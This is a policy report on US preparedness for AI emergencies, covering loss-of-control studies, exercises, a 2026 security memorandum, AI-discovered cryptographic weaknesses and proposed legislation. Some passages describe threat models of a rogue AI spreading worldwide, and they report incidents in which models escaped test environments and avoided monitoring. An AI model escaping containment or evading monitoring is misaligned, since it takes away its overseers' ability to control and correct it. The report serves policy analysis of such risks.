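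They argue that preparation also protects the industry, because without it one bad accident could set AI back for years, as they think Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power. Their most useful suggestion may be the contingency plans, which cost little and can be ready before people agree on how likely a disaster is. Making CAISI the lead would settle who advises the president on the technology but leave open who runs the response, because the head of a small Commerce Department unit can't direct the FBI or NSA.

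RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the government, has concentrated on loss of control. Elika Somani and colleagues, in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), found that governments and companies lacked even a shared definition of such an incident, which makes it hard to agree when to raise the alarm. Michael Vermeer, in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), examined three last resorts against an AI system that had spread around the world: destroying electronics with high-altitude nuclear explosions, shutting down the internet, and releasing specialised AI to hunt the rogue one. All three could do enormous damage and might not work. This is a strong argument for spending money on preparing to respond in the first few hours, while there are few copies of the AI and the company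 still knows where they are.

RAND has also run exercises in which players act as cabinet members at an NSC meeting. In a scenario called "Robot Insurgency", they had to respond to cyberattacks on American infrastructure without knowing the source. One possibility was an AI system acting by itself. The response depended heavily on the source, because a government that blames a foreign state may want to retaliate, but if an AI is out of control, it may need that same state's help to shut down servers. The players needed faster ways to identify the source of an attack, and they needed working channels to other governments to be in place already.

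CISA held two exercises in 2024 with a more practical purpose. In June, more than 50 specialists from agencies and companies spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia responding to a simulated security incident in an AI system. About 150 people joined the second exercise, in San Francisco in September. CISA used the results to write a playbook, published in January 2025, on what companies should voluntarily share with the government and each other. The playbook mostly covers attacks on AI systems, so it would give engineers facing other kinds of AI emergency a useful contact but little guidance on what to do.

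Exercises are poor evidence of what a president would do, since the players are few and know that nobody will be hurt. They are very good at revealing when two agencies both expect to be in charge, but as Crimson Contagion showed, someone then has to fix the problem.

### The June 2026 memorandum

Trump's main directive on AI and national security is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June. It replaced Biden's memorandum of October 2024. Most of it is about getting the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, but several clauses would matter in an emergency.

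One gives the Defense and Energy Secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the director of the NSA 120 days, until 3 October, to partner with willing companies to protect the most advanced American AI. The partnerships may include sharing intelligence about threats, testing defences together, helping to vet staff, and improving the physical and cyber security of data centres. They also cover "malicious distillation", which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

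This is the government's clearest instruction to protect models and data centres, but much of it is optional. Companies can choose whether to take part, and a partnership may cover data-centre security but doesn't have to. The work has four leads and no one to settle disputes among them. The four don't include Homeland Security, which normally helps private companies defend their buildings and networks.

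Another clause directs the Office of Personnel Management to start setting up a reserve of outside AI experts the government could call on. A reserve is sensible for emergencies, but this one has the same conflict-of-interest problem as the proposed Tech Force Reserve, so officials should decide in advance what information each reservist may see.

A third clause calls for a joint strategy, also within 120 days, on AI risk management and basic security practices. The strategy covers the national security agencies' own systems, not the whole country.

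The memorandum defines "AI incident response" in some detail, from preparation to recovery, but never uses the term again. Perhaps a drafter removed the clause that needed it, or the clause is in the secret annex that was due in early September. The public text names no one to lead in a crisis. It is not addressed to the Commerce Secretary, who oversees CAISI, or the Health Secretary, who would handle an outbreak.

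The memorandum could even make one kind of emergency harder to manage. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or change it significantly, without the government's approval. This makes sense for a system in use on a battlefield, but if a developer discovered that the same model was dangerous, it couldn't switch off the military's copy. The developer would have to reach someone at the Defense Department who was available immediately and able to decide what to do.

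Civil liberties groups have a different objection. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) describes the memorandum as paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. The memorandum does repeat that agencies must obey the law, but it leaves much of the detail to later policies, some of them secret.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

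The government had a real test on Saturday 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This cryptography relies on mathematical problems that are extremely hard to solve. Because the weaknesses are in the mathematics, nobody can patch them, and users have to move to other methods. NIST already had replacements, called post-quantum standards because they are meant to withstand future quantum computers.

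The joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), describes no immediate threat to the public. The companies reported the weaknesses to the government first and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They kept their methods secret and moved up the date for switching their own systems, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

The story had begun months earlier:

- Summer: Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work, and it isn't clear that all of them did. This account comes from VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, who doesn't name his sources.
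- 30 November: Anthropic published a separate finding, a theoretical attack on two of the post-quantum standards themselves. It had shown the work to outside cryptographers and the government beforehand.
- 2 December: NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. Eight technology companies backed the call, and British and Australian agencies also urged a faster move, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.
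- 3 December: Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. It had learned of it from the United States through classified channels, as Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports.
- 5 December: the two companies and Clayton issued coordinated statements.

Some of these steps followed arrangements that already existed, and others were new:

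| Step | Standing arrangement | What people had to improvise |
|---|---|---|
| Companies warn the government | Testing agreements with CAISI, and a custom among security researchers of warning defenders first | The disclosure itself, which no public federal rule clearly required |
| Officials ask for a pause | None that is public | All of it |
| NSA issues its warning | NSA's responsibility for the security of military and intelligence systems | The timing, which was earlier than the companies had expected |
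| Users switch to new methods | NIST's standards, federal deadlines and a purchasing rule | The companies' own faster timetable |
| The United States briefs Britain | Classified channels between the two countries' agencies | Very little |
| Officials inform the public | Joint statements by the cyber agencies | A shared message with the companies, which took until Saturday |

The standing arrangements worked well. New equipment for national security systems has to use the post-quantum methods from 1 January 2027 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*), so NSA could tell buyers to hurry towards a date they already knew. Trump had also signed an order in June with deadlines for other agencies. (Otto gives 2030 as the new deadline for completing the move. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for the rest.)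 Britain's agency was equally prepared, and could confirm the discovery within a day and keep its existing timetable. The two countries' cyber agencies, with those of Australia, Canada and New Zealand, had also issued a joint statement on AI in June (NSA, *News & Highlights*).

Public communication went much worse. On 2 December NSA told one group of operators to hurry, while NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director told everyone in a joint statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Both messages were reasonable, but people had trouble reconciling them. Neither message made clear whether the warning concerned the paper Anthropic had published two days before. Otto linked the warning to the paper, while Matishak and Martin couldn't tell whether they were connected. A British official, Ollie Whitehouse, cleared this up the next day by telling journalists that the new discovery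 was "not in the same ballpark".

By then there were rumours that AI had almost solved P versus NP, a famous problem with large consequences for encryption. Bitcoin fell sharply. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes Saturday's statements as an attempt to avoid more of this confusion, and quotes a US official assuring people that they didn't need to hoard food. One spokesperson could have prevented some of the confusion on Wednesday by distinguishing the two discoveries in one sentence.

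The request to pause is the hardest step to judge. Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption, and a pause would leave less to steal. In their statement, the companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser for the opposite view, that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. Both arguments depend on how close Chinese researchers already are, which only the intelligence agencies might know. A short pause on developing practical attacks seems wise until users have switched. A pause on looking for weaknesses would be harder to justify, because defenders also need warning of them.

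Officials should be careful about drawing comfort from this case, because they had months to prepare, replacements were available, and the companies came forward by choice. If the companies hadn't come forward, Executive Order 14409 would have been little help, since its voluntary window depends on a planned release and these models were unreleased. Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws, isn't designed for flaws that software can't fix. If a model were loose on foreign servers, officials would have to improvise nearly every step in the table in a single day.

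### The danger of misuse

A power to stop a dangerous model could also be used to punish a company that has annoyed the president, or to take control of its technology. Presidents of both parties have stretched emergency laws. Biden tried to use the Covid emergency to cancel student debt, but the Supreme Court stopped him in 2023. Trump declared an emergency in 2019 to pay for a border wall after Congress refused most of the money, and another in 2025 to impose tariffs. Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the president can veto it, as Trump did twice over the wall. The emergency President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 is still in force.

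Hegseth has already threatened to use the Defense Production Act against an AI company, Anthropic, in a dispute over the terms of a contract, even though no model was out of control. He then labelled the company a risk to the military's supply chain instead. A federal judge in California found in March that the label was probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism.

Officials put pressure on companies even without a shutdown power, which weakens some people's argument that the government is safer without one. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and he compares NSA's hidden role to "a secret regulatory regime". He thinks the government handled the encryption problem sensibly, and it may have. But a company that receives a private request from NSA can't easily tell whether it may refuse, and courts and most of Congress never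 hear about the request. A formal emergency at least comes with a declaration, a stated legal basis and someone the company can sue.

A vague power to halt any "dangerous" AI would be worse than the present muddle, because almost any model would qualify. A narrow plan for loss of control would be much harder to abuse, and Trump could sign most of it now:

1. The Homeland Security Secretary declares the emergency after CAISI and NSA confirm in writing that a model is acting outside its developer's control and that the developer can't stop it alone.
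2. The secretary leads, and the chief of staff settles disputes between agencies within two hours.
3. The government asks the company to act before using any legal power. Justice Department lawyers prepare the possible orders in advance and record which ones they doubt.
4. Companies call CISA's operations centre, which has staff on duty day and night. The National Cyber Director informs allies, and one named official speaks to the public.
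5. The emergency ends after 14 days unless the president renews it in writing. The relevant committees of Congress receive the written finding within 48 hours, and the public gets an account within 90 days, without the secret details.

The two agencies in the first step could be wrong or too slow. Waiting for both might delay the response by an hour when every hour matters, so the company should be free to shut down its own systems without waiting for anyone.

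Officials should practise the plan with the companies' engineers at least twice a year. In one of those exercises, a White House aide should demand a declaration even though the model is working normally, to test whether anyone in the room is willing and able to refuse. A president determined to misuse the plan could still rewrite it or dismiss the people who would refuse, and only Congress and the courts could prevent that.

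## Making the arrangements last and keeping them answerable

The next president can revoke an emergency plan that exists only in a presidential order. Biden's main AI order, Executive Order 14110, lasted less than 15 months before Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, along with 77 other Biden-era orders and memoranda.

### What survived the revocation

Revoking the order didn't undo what agencies had already done under it. Three days later Trump therefore told three White House advisers to review all of it. The text in the Federal Register also directs agencies to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicts with the new policy, and to grant exemptions in the meantime. It sets no date for finishing the review and doesn't require anyone to publish the results, but the fate of the main pieces is known:

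| Begun or required under Biden's order | What happened to it | What it rested on |
|---|---|---|
| White House AI Council | Ended in January 2025 | The order alone |
| Companies' reports on safety tests of the largest models | Ended in January 2025 | The order's use of the Defense Production Act, and a rule that Commerce never finished |
| Homeland Security's AI board of company heads and academics | Ended in January 2025 | The department's own decision |
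| OMB's memoranda on using and buying AI | Rewritten in April 2025 | Statutes of 2020 and 2022 that require such guidance |
| Agencies' public lists of their AI uses | Continued | The 2022 statute, which requires them for five years |
| US AI Safety Institute | Renamed CAISI in June 2025 | Commerce's general powers |
| Research computing pilot for academics | Continued | The National Science Foundation's general powers |
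| Changes to visas for skilled workers | Continued | A regulation finished in December 2024 |

The council and the reporting duty ended first because they rested only on the order. If Commerce had finished its regulation on reporting, Trump's officials would normally have had to propose a repeal, take comments and defend their reasons in court, as they would to undo the visa changes, which were made by regulation.

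The statutes required OMB to have guidance but let OMB change its content. OMB replaced both memoranda on 3 April 2025, ten days late. It merged Biden's two categories, AI that affects people's rights and AI that affects their safety, into one called "high-impact AI", but kept many of the safeguards, such as testing before use. It also kept a chief AI officer in each agency, though no statute required one.

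CAISI survived for the same reason, but nothing in law would prevent a commerce secretary from closing it.

### When to ask for a law

A presidential order is enough for work inside the executive branch that will finish within one presidency or that the next president will probably want too. A law is worth the trouble of passing when companies must do something they might refuse, such as report on unreleased models, or when an agency needs to keep specialists for many years. But a law doesn't guarantee that an agency will put in the effort. OMB, for example, missed its 2021 deadline under the AI in Government Act by more than two years.

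The first drawback is delay. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 about two months after the White House briefing on Mythos. Congress held hearings and wrote bills all summer, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) had reported a day earlier that the chance to legislate before the November elections was essentially gone. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again, with Democrats in control.

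Laws also go out of date. Biden's 2023 order applied its reporting requirement to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the main bill now before Congress starts with the same threshold. Since 2023, developers have learned to get far more out of each operation, so a model below the threshold today can be more capable than the ones the order's drafters had in mind.

A sensible compromise is a law that sets the duty and names the agency, lets the agency adjust the numbers by regulation, and expires after a few years so that Congress has to review it. But Congress may not renew it in time, as happened in autumn 2025, when the 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks lapsed for six weeks.

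### What Congress was considering in late 2026

#### A legal basis for CAISI

In 2024 a Senate committee and a House committee each approved a bill to establish the AI Safety Institute, or a similar body, in law, but neither bill was enacted. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a broad draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would write existing federal AI programmes into law and override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

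A statute would let CAISI plan beyond the next budget and make it much harder to close. Some conservatives have worried that a permanent testing centre would grow into a regulator. Congress might also list the tests CAISI must run, leaving it stuck with that list when the dangers change. A short statute that establishes the centre, authorises several years of funding and requires it to publish results would avoid most of these risks.

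#### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan turned part of their draft into a separate bill, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July with two other Republicans and two other Democrats. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, describes how it would work, based largely on the sponsors' summary:

- Large developers would write and publish a plan covering catastrophic risks, the security of their models and their response to incidents, and would have to follow it.
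- They would report safety incidents. State attorneys general could ask to receive the reports.
- The very largest would hire outside auditors licensed by the Commerce Department.
- An under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for the plans and could update the computing threshold.

Obernolte argues that the bill protects Americans from catastrophic risk and gives developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A single national standard would spare companies from following different rules in different states. Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, likes that the bill covers only a handful of companies.

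Critics say that it leaves too much to those companies. In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate for standards that the government sets and enforces, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. Their letter, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), doesn't name the FRONTIER Act. The act would require independent audits of the biggest developers, but it wouldn't leave states free to go further. Whether it met the demand for government standards would depend on how strict Commerce's requirements turned out to be. After the Hugging Face attack, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add language on containing models, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

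The president may be a larger obstacle to AI legislation than Congress. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that in mid-September Congress had no consensus and Trump still opposed regulation. Two weeks later he signed the White House Accord, which says that laws may eventually make sense, so his opposition may not be absolute.

#### Anthropic's draft and its court test

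On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

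Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act:

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Need a licence | Certify themselves |
| Stronger federal rules later | Commerce can write them | Only Congress can |
| State laws on frontier AI | Overridden | Overridden, and states also couldn't suspend a model over catastrophic risk |
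| Company security, containment failures and AI that does AI research | Weaker | Stronger |

Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects unlicensed auditors to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving it unblocked. The court would also decide every question "without deference" to Commerce. Courts already interpret statutes for themselves, but they usually give weight to an agency's technical judgement, and under this draft they wouldn't.

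Anthropic's spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The company promised to change the wording on state laws after the criticism. Its disputes with the administration in 2026 give it an obvious reason to want a judge involved. A court hearing would make it harder for the government to treat Anthropic that way again, or to do the same to any competitor that displeased a later president.

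At the other extreme, a bipartisan bill from July would let Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. That is a much lower threshold than imminent harm, and several models already on sale might meet it.

Congress could let an official halt a model for 72 hours on a written finding by CAISI and the NSA. A longer halt would need approval from a judge, who would weigh the harm of extending it against the harm of lifting it. The government could act immediately, and a company with a good case would have its model halted for only three days.

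#### The Cantwell and Rounds letter

On 13 October, without waiting for a bill, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to Clayton and Kratsios to ask for a national response built on standards, testing, auditing and defensive AI. Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and Rounds is a Republican who chairs the Senate's subcommittee on military cybersecurity. According to the Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, their reason was that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" in which models escaped test environments, avoided monitoring or did other unexpected things.

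The senators want CAISI to have the money and expertise to keep up with frontier models. They also want the national laboratories to be able to test models independently, with qualified private testers adding capacity. This work could begin without a new law, and the proposals are hard to dismiss as an attack on Trump because they have support from both parties. But the senators' letter isn't binding, and they are asking the White House for a budget that only Congress can provide. They could do more for CAISI by putting a specific amount of funding in a spending bill.

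### The order against state AI laws

States don't take orders from the president. When Trump wanted to stop them from regulating AI, he therefore had to work through federal lawsuits, grants and rules. His order of 11 December 2025, in the Federal Register (2025), gives out these jobs:

- The attorney general forms a task force within 30 days whose only responsibility is to challenge state AI laws in court.
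- The commerce secretary publishes a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days, and makes the states on it ineligible for part of the federal broadband money. Other agencies consider similar conditions on their grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission considers a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override state ones.
- The Federal Trade Commission explains when federal law on deception overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs".
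- Two White House advisers draft a bill to override conflicting state laws.

The bill must leave alone state laws on child safety, most laws on data centres, and states' own use of AI. Those exceptions apply only to the bill, so they don't limit the lawsuits or the grant conditions.

Trump's reason was that 50 sets of rules would burden companies, especially small ones, during a race with foreign rivals. That burden is real, but so far the states have passed the only binding American rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models. If a lawsuit overturned those rules and no federal law replaced them, some of that risk would no longer be covered by binding rules.

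An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the task force has to convince judges. It argues that states are regulating beyond their borders, but in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork even though it mostly affected farmers in other states. It also argues that some laws force companies to speak against their will. That argument is probably stronger, because courts have blocked parts of state disclosure laws on that ground.

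The visible results have been modest. The Justice Department set up the task force on time, in January 2026. In July the administration published a proposal aimed at state AI laws that singled out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination". Colorado had already repealed the ban by then, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026). Federal pressure may have contributed to the repeal, but the governor had had doubts about the law since signing it in 2024. In August the department filed a statement supporting Elon Musk's xAI in its suit against a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Such a statement gives the court the government's opinion without making the government a party to the case.

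The states don't seem to have been deterred. In September Minnesota's attorney general joined a bipartisan group of 26 in asking Congress for comprehensive AI rules, according to his office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October, accusing it of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests. The states relied on ordinary consumer protection laws, which the order barely affects.

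The order is better drafted than Executive Order 14409 because most of its clauses have one lead, a product and a date. But coordination can only align powers the federal government has. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Justice Department now has a second task force, on the criminal and civil misuse of AI, which is the department's main link to the Super Intelligence Force. This task force will often need help from the attorneys general of the same states whose laws the department's other task force is trying to defeat.

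### Four objections to a strong White House role

#### Companies capture the process

AI companies read the draft of Executive Order 14409 when most departments had not, and under the accord they choose their own auditors. PCAST, which is writing the task force's study of AI risk, includes the heads of Meta and Nvidia. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, told ABC News that big technology companies' efforts at self-regulation "have been a proven failure" (*Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

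Andrew Ferguson, her successor, is also suspicious. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, he doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules while seeking antitrust exemptions that would let them agree to limit AI development. The two requests can be consistent, though. Competitors that agree to slow down may break antitrust law, so a company that sincerely wants a joint limit would need an exemption.

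The best reply to the charge of capture is that officials can't write workable rules without the people who build the models. The companies also want different things, and the export controls of June 2026 show that the government is willing to hurt one of them. But officials don't have to consult the companies first or in private. The White House could send a draft to the departments before any company sees it, and later publish the companies' comments.

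#### Officials have conflicts of interest

Federal law bars officials, including temporary ones, from working on matters that affect their own finances, but the White House can grant a waiver. David Sacks received waivers for his work on crypto and AI while he kept his job at his investment firm. In November 2025 the New York Times counted 708 technology investments he still held, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Sacks denied wrongdoing. He and his firm had sold more than $200 million of crypto-related holdings before he advised on crypto.

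A ban on people with industry ties would exclude many of those who understand the technology. It would be fairer to let them advise but not decide, require them to sell holdings in the companies most affected, and publish each waiver before the work starts.

Ferguson's conflict of interest comes from holding two roles, so selling shares wouldn't solve it. As a vice chair of the task force, he wants companies to cooperate with the accord, but as chairman of the commission, he is investigating two of them. He could go easy on a company that helps the task force or, just as plausibly, use the investigation to make one cooperate. Gold (2026), in *FTC advancing on its AI safety probe*, reports doubts about how deep the investigation will go under an administration that regulates lightly. The accord is also an agreement among competitors, and his own agency might someday have to judge whether it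 is legal.

Ferguson should either leave the accord to Clayton or hand decisions about the investigation to another commissioner, in writing. His supporters could reasonably say that the task force needs someone who can enforce the law, but a commission lawyer could advise it on enforcement. In March 2025, Trump dismissed the commission's two Democrats, the colleagues most likely to insist on this separation.

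#### Secrecy prevents checking

Outsiders can't read the testing framework, the annex to the June memorandum or NSA's private requests to companies. Some of this secrecy is clearly justified, because publishing details of the cryptographic weaknesses would have helped the attackers officials were worried about. But secrecy also hides mistakes, so an official who has quietly rejected a model for a bad reason is unlikely to hear that the reason was bad.

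Most of these documents would work well as public rules with a classified annex, as in the redrafted framework clause. A few outsiders with security clearances could check the annex, and the public part should explain how to appeal.

#### A strong centre concentrates power

A White House that can make every agency act together on AI can also direct them against one company, state or critic. Putting testing, contracts and investigations under one coordinator would make this easier, because a company that lost an argument with that person would have no other office to appeal to.

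However, a president can already direct these agencies, and the Defense Department acted against Anthropic without a coordinator's help. A formal process leaves documents that a court or committee can demand later. The risk is smallest when the coordinator can set priorities and deadlines but cannot decide the result of a test, who wins a contract or who is investigated.

### Which safeguards answer which objection

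| Safeguard | Answers best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of rules, comments and waivers | Capture, conflicts of interest | Can't cover what must stay secret |
| Inspectors general | Conflicts of interest, misuse inside one agency | The president can dismiss them |
| Audits by GAO | Secrecy, exaggerated claims of success | GAO can recommend changes but not order them |
| Reports to Congress | Secrecy, concentration of power | Committees may not follow up, above all when the president's party runs them |
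| Courts | Concentration of power | Someone with a legal injury has to sue |

Publication is the easiest of these, and the law already requires some of it. A 1972 law requires federal advisory committees with outside members to announce their meetings and open most of their records to the public. It covers PCAST but not a group made up entirely of officials, as the Super Intelligence Force appears to be. A federal appeals court also ruled in 1996 that the NSC doesn't have to answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act. Moving AI work from a department to the White House can therefore keep records of that work from the public even when none of it is classified.

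Inspectors general are well suited to checking a testing programme because they can read secret files and question staff. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without giving Congress the legally required notice. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law, but did not reinstate them. The White House staff has no inspector general. The four leaders of the task force come from agencies that have one, so those four offices could examine its work together, and Congress could tell them to.

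GAO generally starts an audit when a committee asks for one or a law requires it. From January 2027, Democratic chairs can request an audit of the testing framework and demand documents from the agencies. They will find it easier to question Clayton about intelligence than about his White House role, because presidents usually resist letting their advisers testify. A short statute could require him or his successor to report twice a year on which models the government reviewed, which it restricted and under what law, with a classified annex for the intelligence committees.

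Courts are the strongest protection for a company that the government has punished unlawfully, as Anthropic's case in March suggested. They offer much less to people who want the government to do more. Trump's AI orders end with a clause stating that they create no enforceable rights, so if an agency ignores its instructions, a hospital left exposed to attack can't use the order to sue. Not every company will go to court, either. Anthropic could afford to fight the Defense Department, but a start-up that gets most of its income from federal contracts probably couldn't.
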